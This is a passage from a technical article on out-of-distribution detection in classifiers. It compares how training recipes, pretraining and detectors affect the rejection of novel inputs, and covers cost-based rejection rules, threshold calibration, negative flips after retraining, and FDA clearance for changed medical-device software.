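However, the same pooling also hides much of the decline, because the large differences between detectors and between kinds of novelty obscure the effect of the training recipe. Averaging each network's results before computing the correlation removes those differences. Recalculated from the averages in the supplement, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance is about 0.74 for the 29 networks less accurate than the ordinary one and −0.58 for the 27 at or above its accuracy. The average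 detector therefore does get noticeably worse as accuracy rises among the most accurate networks.

The nine most accurate networks all use modern combined recipes, so the decline mostly reflects a difference between those recipes and simpler ones, and doesn't show that accuracy itself harms detection. Within the augmentation, self-supervised and modern-recipe groups, Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

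### What mixing images does to the features

Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. Like Mixup, CutMix combines two images and their labels, but it pastes a patch of one image onto the other instead of blending them. TorchVision 2 uses both techniques, along with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. The novel images in this comparison came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

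| | Ordinary | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Average feature length, relative to ordinary | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of feature length, relative to ordinary | 1 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FPR95, largest logit | 31% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| FPR95, ReAct | 17% | 40% | 59% | 89% |

Their explanation is that these recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so known and novel images overlap more. TorchVision 2 also leaves many more activations close to zero.

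The logits probably shrink because of the training targets. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, raising the dog logit further above the others always lowers the loss. For a blend that is 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a larger gap raises it. Training on many blends therefore does less to push the logits up.

But shrinkage alone can't explain the loss of detection, because it needn't change the order of the images. The spread within each group matters too. With TorchVision 2, the average feature length on known images is a third of the ordinary network's, but the standard deviation is still three-quarters of the ordinary network's. Relative to the average, the lengths vary more than twice as much, so they are a less reliable sign of familiarity.

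Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a small dataset. Training with Mixup raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered the energy score's average AUROC on six other datasets from 94.5% to 83.5%. The AUROC hardly changed on their open-set benchmarks, where most of the novel images are similar photographs of unseen classes. The drop in AUROC may therefore depend on the kind of novelty as well as on the training recipe.

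### Which detectors suffer most and least?

ReAct and SCALE lose the most detection performance as classification accuracy rises above the ordinary level. Both rely on activation patterns that researchers observed in ordinary ResNet-50s, and mixing images during training changes those patterns. Wang and colleagues likewise found that adding ReAct to the largest-logit score did not improve detection on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained for high accuracy.

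GRAM is much more stable. It records how features vary together at several layers of the network and checks whether a new image follows the same pattern. Its AUROC was on average 1.7 points lower than on the ordinary network. The AUROC of fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, fell by an average of 2.2 points. The nearest-neighbour score was also fairly stable.

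A detector with a large fall can still be a good choice. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, because it does so well on the networks that suit it. GRAM was second with 6.5. The KL-matching detector, which compares an image's softmax output with typical outputs for each class, showed no fall but ranked near the bottom.

GRAM's high rank also depends on the implementation. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report that GRAM's AUROC on ImageNet is only 61.7% for near novelty and 79.7% for far novelty. Krumpl and colleagues used a version closer to the original method, though they also tested on more kinds of novelty.

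The best detector depends on the network. In an analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the particular pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone. When they left out near novelty, on which most detectors do poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

They recommend the leading benchmark methods for ordinary networks. For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, they suggest the nearest-neighbour score, GRAM or RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

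### Adversarial training lowers both

Most of the rise below 76% comes from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it. During training, an algorithm alters each image to increase the network's loss, up to a maximum change *ε*. The table shows five of the settings, with *ε* measured as the length of the change.

| *ε* | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
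| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.05 | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |

Weak adversarial training barely reduces either measure, but strong adversarial training greatly reduces both. Krumpl and colleagues link this to smaller gaps between the logits.

Low accuracy can't fully explain the poor detection. Another ResNet-50 was trained only on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. It classified ordinary photographs less accurately (60.2%) than the adversarial network with *ε* at 3, but its average AUROC was almost five points higher, at 84.7%.

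### Augmentations that improve both

Zhang and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about augmentation. Several of the six methods they tested on ImageNet improved both accuracy and detection. The clearest case was AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image. It raised accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63% and ASH's AUROC on near novelty from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. The researchers suggest that training on varied images makes a network rely more on features that define the object and less on incidental patterns that a novel image might share.

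The two studies agree about AugMix, which has the highest average AUROC of all 56 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study. They probably used the same public AugMix model, since they report identical accuracy for it. They reach different conclusions mainly because they tested different recipes. None of Zhang and colleagues' six methods gave an ImageNet accuracy above 77.63%, and the six did not include plain Mixup, CutMix or any of the modern combined recipes.

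The type of mixing seems to matter. AugMix combines copies of the same image, so the label doesn't change, while Mixup and CutMix combine different images and their labels. RegMixup fits this explanation. It adds Mixup's blends to ordinary training instead of replacing the original images, and its average AUROC was 88.1%, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary network and 84.1% for Mixup. AugMix also trained for longer than the ordinary network, so the augmentation may not fully explain its result.

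In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-200, whether RegMixup helped or harmed novelty detection depended on the detector. Training with RegMixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% but lowered ASH's AUROC on near novelty from 82.4% to 79.4%. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the same network's AUROC rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.1%.

### Pretraining and transformers

Vision transformers are often more accurate than ResNets, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in detection. The two transformers they tested were about 81% accurate, five points above ResNet-50. ReAct and ASH did much worse on the transformers than on ResNet-50, while RMDS did much better. Transformer features can be negative, which is a particular problem for ASH and SCALE. Krumpl and colleagues also found higher accuracy without better detection in four transformers trained only on ImageNet.

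Pretraining can have a larger effect than the choice of architecture. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) tested 296 transformers that all classified the 1,000 ImageNet classes but differed in their pretraining data and training settings. With NINCO as the novel images, the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, had an FPR95 below 30% using the Mahalanobis distance. Networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, commonly had an FPR95 above 90% with the same kind of detector, and the largest logit worked better for these networks.

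Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k may do better partly because that dataset contains some of the "novel" objects. Vaze and colleagues raise this concern about a transformer that departed from their trend, because its pretraining data included the test's novel classes. Such pretraining may be useful in practice, but the test then can't measure how the detector handles objects absent from both the model's pretraining and later training data.

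Small changes in fine-tuning can also make a detector fail. Müller and Hein used synthetic images as an easy test for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.01, the Mahalanobis distance usually had an FPR95 near zero. With a rate of 0.03, its FPR95 never fell below 30%. Accuracy didn't predict which networks would fail, since some that failed were among the most accurate, at over 84%, while some with about 79% accuracy passed.

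Among the transformers in their study that were trained only on ImageNet, more accurate models did detect NINCO images better using the largest logit, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection. This is close to the claim of Vaze and colleagues, but it applies to only one detector and one kind of pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. They left its features unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. This model classified images more accurately than a supervised transformer of the same size and was better at detecting both near and far novelty. Large-scale pretraining can therefore improve both accuracy and detection, though DINOv2, too, may have seen some of the supposedly novel objects during pretraining.

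### When the classifier is mediocre

Two applied studies from 2026 tested detectors on classifiers of brain signals, which are noisier than photographs. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each participant to recognise movements, most of them imagined, from electrical activity at the scalp. They left one movement out of training and tested whether each detector could reject it.

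In the largest dataset, with 62 participants, detection with the softmax score and Monte Carlo dropout was better where classification was better, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random features switched off. DDU and DUQ showed no significant correlation. ReAct gave no general improvement, perhaps because it relies on novel signals producing larger activations than known ones, and the reverse was often true.

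Mulder and colleagues conclude that detection will improve as classifiers do, but their correlation compares different people. When someone's signals are clear, their movements are easier to classify and unfamiliar ones are probably easier to detect, so the correlation doesn't show that better training would improve detection. Another of their datasets is a counterexample, because its networks separated the known movements with an average AUROC of 96%, but the median AUROC of the softmax score for novel movements was only 55%.

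In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three types of epileptic seizure at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 55% to 74%, depending on the types. The best of seven scoring methods, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 66% on rare seizure types absent from training, and GHOST and COSTARR had about 60%. The differences between the leading methods were no larger than the variation between runs.

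Bakhtiarvand and colleagues argue that the classifier's moderate performance limits every scoring method. This is plausible, but they used only one pretrained network, so they couldn't test whether a better one would help. The patients with rare seizures never appeared in training, so the scores may partly reflect unfamiliar patients as well as rare seizures.

A scoring method doesn't change a model's accuracy, but it depends on the model's features, so the detector needs to be tested again on each new version of the model, even a more accurate one.

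## When is a loss of classification accuracy worth accepting?

A loss of classification accuracy is worth accepting when the extra wrong labels do less harm than the novel inputs the system would otherwise have failed to reject. This depends on how common novel inputs are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether a scoring method could reject the same inputs without retraining.

### The model's accuracy and the system's

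Classification accuracy describes the model before it rejects anything. What users experience is closer to the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Suppose an ImageNet classifier has an accuracy of 76.18% and the threshold rejects 5% of known images. The correct classification rate is then

*76.18% − 5% · c*,

where *c* is the share of the rejected known images that the network had labelled correctly. If all of them had the right label, the rate falls to 71.18%. If all of them had the wrong label, it stays at 76.18%.

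Where the system falls in this range depends on how well the score tracks the network's mistakes. If the score were unrelated to them, *c* would equal the accuracy and the rate would be 72.37%. If the score tends to be low for doubtful labels, *c* might be 40%, and the rate would be 74.18%. The system would then be right on 78.1% of the known images it accepts, which is higher than the model's own accuracy.

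A detector can therefore lower the system's accuracy by up to five points without changing the model, which is a larger drop than most training-time methods cause.

### How many accepted inputs are novel?

FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, but an operator may care more about the share of accepted inputs that are novel. Let *π* be the share of all inputs that are novel and *F* the FPR95. The system accepts a share *πF* of all inputs wrongly, as novel ones, and *0.95(1 − π)* as known ones. The novel share of accepted inputs is

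*πF / [πF + 0.95(1 − π)]*.

The table compares two detectors, with FPR95s of 59.76% and 16.53%. That gap is about as wide as the gap between the plain energy score and the best combination of Catalyst and ReAct on ImageNet.

| Novel share of all inputs | Novel share of accepted inputs, FPR95 of 59.76% | Novel share of accepted inputs, FPR95 of 16.53% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
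| 50% | 38.6% | 14.8% |

Mislabelled known images can still be a larger source of error than accepted novel images. With 10% novel inputs and the classifier with 76.18% accuracy, known images that the system accepts and mislabels make up between 16.9% and 21.4% of all inputs. Accepted novel images make up 6.0% with the weaker detector and 1.7% with the stronger one. With a 99% accurate classifier, accepted novel images are the larger source of error, because mislabelled known images make up at most 0.9% of all inputs.

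### A break-even rule for retraining

Suppose retraining lowers accuracy by *ΔA* and FPR95 by *ΔF*. Let *c_w* be the cost of a wrong label on a known input and *c_n* the cost of accepting a novel one. Per input, retraining adds *(1 − π) · ΔA · c_w* in wrong labels and saves *π · ΔF · c_n* in missed novelty. It pays off when

*c_n / c_w > (1 − π) · ΔA / (π · ΔF)*.

If retraining costs one point of accuracy, cuts FPR95 by ten points, and 1% of inputs are novel, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.10) = 9.9. A missed novelty must therefore cost about ten times as much as a misclassification. The required ratio changes quickly with the novelty rate:

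| Novel share of all inputs | How many times costlier a missed novelty must be |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 |

At a novelty rate of 9.1%, retraining breaks even if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Operators rarely know the novelty rate well, and when it is low, a tenfold error in the estimate causes a roughly tenfold error in the ratio of harms required to break even.

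Under this rule, some published trade-offs look easy to justify. The fixed simplex layers of Harun and colleagues lowered accuracy by 0.26 to 0.76 points and FPR95 by 7 to 30 points. At a 1% novelty rate, the required ratios for their three networks are only 1.5, 2.7 and 3.7. But *ΔF* should be measured against the best detector available for the unmodified network. Their baseline was an energy score that did little or no better than chance on two of the three networks. A better scoring method might have achieved much of the reduction in FPR95 without lowering accuracy.

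The rule also counts every lost point of accuracy as a mistake the detector accepts, although the detector may reject some of the newly mislabelled images. A more exact version replaces *ΔA* with the fall in the correct classification rate at the chosen threshold. The rule also treats all wrong labels as equally harmful. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained digit classifiers with letters as outliers, the loss of accuracy was concentrated in the 1s, so an operator for whom 1s matter most would need a separate calculation for them.

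### Measuring labels and rejections together

Accuracy and AUROC, reported separately, don't show whether the detector accepts the images that the network labels correctly. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to measure this. It plots the correct classification rate against the share of novel inputs accepted at each threshold. At the loosest threshold the system accepts everything, so the curve ends at the classification accuracy.

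The area under the curve, AUOSCR, is the probability that a random known input gets the right label and also scores higher than a random novel one. In the earlier example, four known pictures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two novel ones score 0.85 and 0.50. If the network mislabels one known picture, accuracy and AUROC are both 75%, whichever picture it is. If the mislabelled picture scores 0.60, five of the eight known-novel pairs meet both conditions and the area is 62.5%. If it scores 0.95, four pairs do and the area is 50%. As Roady and colleagues note, a method gets a larger area if it rejects inputs it mislabels before those it labels correctly.

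The area can never exceed the accuracy, so retraining that lowers accuracy also lowers the network's highest possible area. Better detection can make up for part of this loss. On the hardest ImageNet test of van den Bergh and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the area with the softmax score by only 0.4.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that AUOSCR has the same weakness as AUROC, because it combines all thresholds while a real system uses one. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that some methods give so many images a probability of 1 that no threshold brings the rate of accepted novel inputs down to the very low level most applications require. The curve then has no left end, and its area is undefined.

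Comparing networks by area and comparing them at a single threshold can give widely different results. With the softmax score on the same ImageNet test, the background-class network was 0.3 points behind the ordinary one by area, but 7.5 points behind in the share of images handled correctly at a threshold chosen beforehand. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this second measure operational open-set accuracy. It gives known and novel images equal weight, which suits an operator who expects half of all inputs to be novel and considers all mistakes equally bad. Other operators would need to reweight the two halves.

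### The best rule for rejecting mistakes and novel inputs

A deployed system usually needs to reject novel inputs and also to withhold doubtful labels on known ones, which is called selective classification. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the best rule for the combined task in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*.

The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let *r(x)* be the probability that the predicted label is wrong if input *x* is known, and *g(x)* the ratio of how common *x* is among novel inputs to how common it is among known ones. If rejecting a known input costs *c_r* and rejecting a novel one costs nothing, the system should reject *x* when

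*c_w · r(x) + c_n · [π / (1 − π)] · g(x) > c_r*.

If there are no novel inputs, the second term disappears and the system follows Chow's classical rule, which rejects any label whose chance of being wrong exceeds *c_r / c_w*.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 10 for a missed novelty and 0.3 for a needless rejection, and 1% of inputs are novel. The factor in front of *g(x)* is then 0.10.

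| Image | *r(x)* | *g(x)* | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.11 | Accept |
| Blurry dog or cat | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Reject |
| Wolf | 0.06 | 5 | 0.57 | Reject |

If only 0.1% of inputs are novel, the wolf's total falls to 0.11 and the system should accept the image, because an image like this is then far more likely to show a dog.

The largest softmax probability estimates only *r(x)*, so it can't replace the full rule. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of an image that fits every known class equally well. With ten known classes, its largest probability is 10% whether the image almost certainly belongs to one of them or is almost certainly novel, so a softmax threshold can't separate the two cases.

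Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, started instead from the requirement that a system accept a fixed minimum share of known inputs, and reached a similar rule. They also proved that the best classifier for the combined task is the best classifier for known inputs. In principle, then, a system never needs to give up accuracy to reject novel inputs, because a separate score can decide what to reject. Real networks may need to because of their limits, such as features that no longer distinguish novel inputs from known ones.

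Another of their theorems, however, shows that without assumptions about the data, no algorithm that learns only from known inputs is guaranteed to get close to the best rule. This is because *g(x)* depends on what the novel inputs are like, and known inputs carry no information about that.

The paper's own method, POSCOD, therefore uses unlabelled inputs like those a deployed system collects. It trains the classifier as usual, then trains a small model on the classifier's features to estimate *g(x)* from the unlabelled mixture. The table shows its results with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The measure combines two errors, misclassifying an accepted known image and accepting a novel one, and averages over thresholds, so lower is better. SSB-hard is a large set of novel classes that resemble the known ones.

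| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| ASH | 19.0% | 13.8% | 7.0% |
| Estimated *g(x)* alone | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| Estimated *g(x)* combined with softmax | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The estimate of *g(x)* alone is worse than the softmax score on two of the three sets because it does little to catch ordinary mistakes. Combining the two cuts the risk by nearly half or more compared with the softmax score alone. However, POSCOD learned from novel images of the same kind as those in the test, an advantage that the softmax score and ASH didn't have. The gain would be smaller if the novel inputs changed after deployment. When Franc and colleagues combined softmax with existing detectors, the improvement on SSB-hard was at most about half a point.

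Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave each of the two scores its own threshold and accepted an input only if it passed both. Their measure, DS-F1, is the harmonic mean of the correct classification rate and the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly labelled. They report its highest value over all pairs of thresholds.

On CIFAR-100 with near novelty, the softmax score alone reached 67.4%, and adding the best second score raised this only to 67.7%. With far novelty, adding the best second score raised the result from 57.0% to 59.2%. Adding a second score can never lower DS-F1, because the second threshold can always be set to accept everything, but this holds only when the tester picks the thresholds on the test data.

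Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the novel images and then tested on handwritten digits. Softmax alone scored 24.4%, ReAct alone 24.9% and the two together 26.0%. The best possible pair of thresholds for the digits would have scored 31.9%. Choosing thresholds without knowing the novel inputs therefore lowered the combined score by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding ReAct to softmax.

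### Do detectors mistake errors for novelty?

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers in *A noisy elephant in the room*. Most of the classifiers were trained on datasets in which 9% to 40% of the labels were wrong. For each classifier, they measured how well the detector distinguished novel images from known images the classifier had labelled correctly, and separately from those it had mislabelled.

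On the mislabelled images, the median AUROC of the softmax score was about 50%, no better than chance. GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance had medians of at least 60%, and no other detector's median exceeded 55%. More accurate classifiers were hardly better. Noisy labels aren't the only cause, since pretrained networks for bird species and aircraft had the same problem even with clean labels.

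Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy and novelty detection often rise together, as Vaze and colleagues found. With accuracy *A*, the overall AUROC is

*A · AUROC_right + (1 − A) · AUROC_wrong*,

where the two AUROCs compare novel images with correctly labelled and mislabelled known ones. If these are 90% and 50%, a classifier with 95% accuracy has an overall AUROC of 88%, and one with 60% accuracy has 74%. The more accurate classifier looks better at detecting novelty only because it has fewer mistakes for the detector to confuse with novel images.

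Whether this confusion matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person reviews every rejected image, it is useful to reject a dog that the classifier mislabelled, and AUROC wrongly counts this against the detector. Rejecting such images also keeps *c* low, and so the correct classification rate high. But if rejected images trigger an alarm or go into a collection of possible new classes, the mislabelled dogs are false alarms, and a weak classifier would produce many of them.

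### Can training for novelty make ordinary errors harder to detect?

In theory, outlier exposure can make confidence a worse guide to which labels are reliable, because it lowers the network's confidence on known images that resemble the outliers, even when their labels are reliable. Suppose a network has ten classes and a penalty weight of 1, so the training target for outliers is 0.1 for each class. One image is 90% likely to be a dog if it is known, but such images are equally common among known images and outliers, so the ideal output for dog is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50. Another image is only 60% likely to be a dog but resembles no outlier, so its output stays at 0.60, which is higher than the output for the known image with the more reliable label.

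The experimental evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, an augmentation rather than a novelty loss. CutMix raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% and helped one of the scores detect handwritten digits, but it made the softmax score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also cite work by Jaeger and colleagues and by Bernhardt and colleagues in which better novelty detection did not always bring better error detection.

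Li and colleagues compared the overall effect using DS-AURC, the share of accepted inputs that are either misclassified or novel, averaged over all levels of acceptance. A lower score is better.

| Scores | Training | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | Ordinary | 20.2% | 36.8% |
| Softmax only | CutMix | 25.8% | 42.7% |
| Softmax and nearest neighbour | Ordinary | 19.7% | 33.5% |
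| Softmax and nearest neighbour | CutMix | 21.7% | 31.2% |

When a nearest-neighbour score is used to detect novelty, networks trained with CutMix detect far novelty better than those trained ordinarily, so much of the harm comes from using softmax both to classify and to detect novelty.

Training for error detection can have the opposite side effect. SURE, a training recipe designed to expose a network's mistakes, raised accuracy to 80.6% and DS-F1 on near novelty from 67.4% to 68.1%, but lowered DS-F1 on far novelty from 57.0% to 53.1%. Li and colleagues then removed two of its components, replaced others and added an augmentation that mixes in other pictures. The new version, SURE+, reached 81.7% accuracy and a DS-F1 of 70.7% on near and 61.4% on far novelty. The goals therefore don't have to conflict, although they report no such test of outlier exposure itself.

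### Known classes in unfamiliar conditions

All the calculations above assume that the system keeps accepting 95% of known inputs. That assumption fails if conditions change, because detectors often treat a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting as novel.

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors in a setting they call full-spectrum detection. They added three kinds of images to the known ImageNet test set: images with corruptions such as blur, renderings in other styles such as paintings, and newly collected ordinary photographs. The detector should accept all of them. For most detectors, AUROC on near novelty fell by more than ten points. With the softmax score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near novelty and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far novelty.

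MOS had the smallest drop on near novelty, from 72.9% to 66.2%, but it also lost the most accuracy of the training-time methods tested on ImageNet. AugMix is a better choice because it raises accuracy on ordinary images too. Combined with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, it reached 69.7%, versus 61.2% for SHE on the ordinary network. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features also beat a supervised transformer of the same size in the full-spectrum test.

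Some of these rejections help the operator. The ordinary network labels only 54.4% of the full-spectrum known images correctly, compared with 76.2% of the standard ones. If the network would have labeled a painting of a dog as a cat, rejecting the painting prevents an error, but full-spectrum AUROC counts the rejection as a failure.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid this problem by changing the question from whether an input is familiar to whether its label will be right. They show that the best score is then

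*p_c(x) / p_w(x)*,

where *p_c* is how common *x* is among inputs that the classifier labels correctly and *p_w* how common it is among those it labels wrongly. Every label on a novel input is wrong, so novel inputs count towards *p_w* without needing a category of their own.

One of their scores estimates the ratio by comparing an input's Mahalanobis distance from training images that the network labelled correctly with its distance from those it mislabelled. They report that their scores outperform existing ones on image and language tasks in changed conditions. But the estimate of *p_w* comes only from mistakes on the training data. A network that has nearly memorised its training set mislabels few training images, and those few may look nothing like the novel inputs it later receives.

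## How can a detector be added to a model already in use?

Which detectors an operator can add depends on how much of the model they can access. A company that rents a classifier over the internet may see only its outputs, while the company that trained it has the weights and the training images. More access allows more methods, including some that change labels users already rely on.

| What the operator can reach | What they can add | Data needed | Can existing labels change? |
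|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | A second network that examines the input itself | Known inputs, and outliers for some designs | No |
| Class probabilities | Largest softmax probability | Known inputs for the threshold | No |
| Logits | Largest logit, energy score | Known inputs for the threshold | No |
| Activations and logits | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbour, GHOST, a parallel monitor, a head on frozen features | Known inputs to fit the detector (usually labelled), and others for the threshold | No |
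| Weights | COSTARR, activation editing | The same | Only if the edited pass also supplies the label |
| Weights and training data | Any training-time method or architectural change | The training set, and often outliers | Yes |

The energy score cannot be used with a service that returns only probabilities, because softmax removes the overall level of the logits. An energy score computed from the logarithms of the probabilities is zero for every input.

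### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold without any novel inputs by scoring known inputs held out of training and choosing the threshold that rejects an acceptable share of them. Training images work poorly for this because a network usually fits them more closely than new images, so the resulting threshold rejects too many known inputs once the system is in use.

Suppose a low score means novelty. The operator sorts the scores of *n* calibration inputs from lowest to highest and rejects anything that scores below the *k*-th. If a new known input comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of rejection is therefore

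*k / (n + 1)*.

With 999 calibration inputs and *k* at 50, the chance is 5%.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With the one set they actually have, the true rejection rate will be somewhat higher or lower:

| Calibration inputs | *k* | Average rejection rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 50 | 5% | 0.7 points |
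| 9,999 | 500 | 5% | 0.2 points |

A separate threshold for each class would spread the rejections more evenly across classes, but it needs 999 inputs per class, or about a million images for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The calculation also assumes that the calibration inputs resemble those the system will receive. Recent inputs from the live system are the best match, but someone has to label them because they may include novel inputs. If 2% of the unlabelled inputs are novel and all of these score in the lowest 5%, a threshold that rejects that 5% rejects only about 3% of known inputs.

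### Why sample novel inputs can mislead

If an operator chooses the detector and threshold that best separate some examples of novel inputs from familiar ones, the detector may work only for that kind of novelty.

For example, Müller and Hein tested transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On the hard cases in NINCO, the largest logit had an FPR95 of roughly 45% to 60%, much worse than the best Mahalanobis detectors, so an operator whose only samples were NINCO images would choose Mahalanobis. But for many of these models, Mahalanobis failed to reject simple synthetic images such as noise, while the largest logit had an FPR95 close to zero on these images for all of the models.

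Benchmarks have had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for tuning detectors on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD v1.5 tunes on separate novel images whose classes don't appear in the test sets. This is much fairer, but for ImageNet the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets. A deployed system's novel inputs may not come from the same source as the samples used to tune its detector.

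It is safer to set the threshold on known inputs alone and use the novel samples to compare detectors. These novel samples should cover several kinds of novelty, with at least one kind held back for the final test.

### What retraining does to individual predictions

Retraining can cause problems even if average accuracy stays the same, because the new model makes different mistakes. Predictive churn is the share of predictions that change between a model's old and new versions. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) distinguishes harmful changes from the rest. The harmful changes are negative flips, where the old model labelled an input correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A change from a wrong label to the right one is welcome, and a change between two wrong labels makes little difference.

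Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that the old model labels correctly and the new one labels incorrectly. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. After retraining, it corrects 40 of its earlier mistakes (positive flips) but mislabels 40 pictures it used to get right (negative flips). Accuracy is still 90%, but the negative flip rate is 4%. The change in accuracy shows only the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

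Yan and colleagues measured how many new mistakes can go unnoticed when the error rate barely changes. They trained the same network twice on ImageNet with the same data and method. The error rate went from 30.24% to 30.29%, but the negative flip rate was 6.44%. On 50,000 test images, that is about 3,200 that the first network classified correctly and the second got wrong. The second network corrected almost as many of the first one's mistakes.

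*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) describes an update as a switch between two of the many models that fit the same data almost equally well. Some churn, meaning changes in individual predictions, is therefore likely even when the task stays the same.

Yan and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips. Their focal distillation adds a penalty to the training loss for each image *x*,

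*[α + β · 1(old model right)] · ½‖z_new(x) − z_old(x)‖²*,

where *z_new* and *z_old* are the logits of the two models, and the bracket gives extra weight to images that the old model labelled correctly. The new model stays close to the old one mainly where the old one was right.

| Update on ImageNet | Error rate, old → new | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.24% → 30.29% | 6.44% |
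| Focal distillation | 30.24% → 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles for both old and new | 26.07% → 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removes nearly two-thirds of the flips and lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points. The ensembles do better, but they have about 16 times as many parameters and help only if the deployed model is already an ensemble.

Adding classes makes negative flips more common. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on some of the classes in a dataset, then trained a new one on all of them. On the original classes, the negative flip rate was 9.15% for ImageNet and 14.04% for CIFAR-100. They attribute this partly to smaller margins, since more classes share the same space. Their training method reduced the rates to about 6% on ImageNet and 9% on CIFAR-100. In another ImageNet comparison, 6.14% of the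 images were negative flips even though the new model was over three percentage points more accurate on the original classes.

None of these experiments added a novelty loss, so none measured the flip rate for outlier exposure or a background class. A short fine-tuning run from the deployed weights may well flip fewer labels than training from scratch. A background class also adds only one output, whereas Ricci and colleagues added many. An operator who retrains for novelty detection should count the flips directly, which requires only a labelled test set and both versions of the model.

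Eliminating every negative flip is probably unrealistic. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* reports that this was infeasible even on small datasets. It proposes keeping the old model and choosing between the two models' answers according to their confidence, so the operator has to run both.

### What a change can trigger for a medical device

In some fields, changing a model can also require a regulator's clearance. In the United States, manufacturers of many medical devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a premarket notification (510(k)). According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which gives non-binding advice on a binding rule, a software change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. A complete rewrite of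 a core algorithm may need one even if the manufacturer claims the same performance. By the same reasoning, a retrained diagnostic classifier may need one even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

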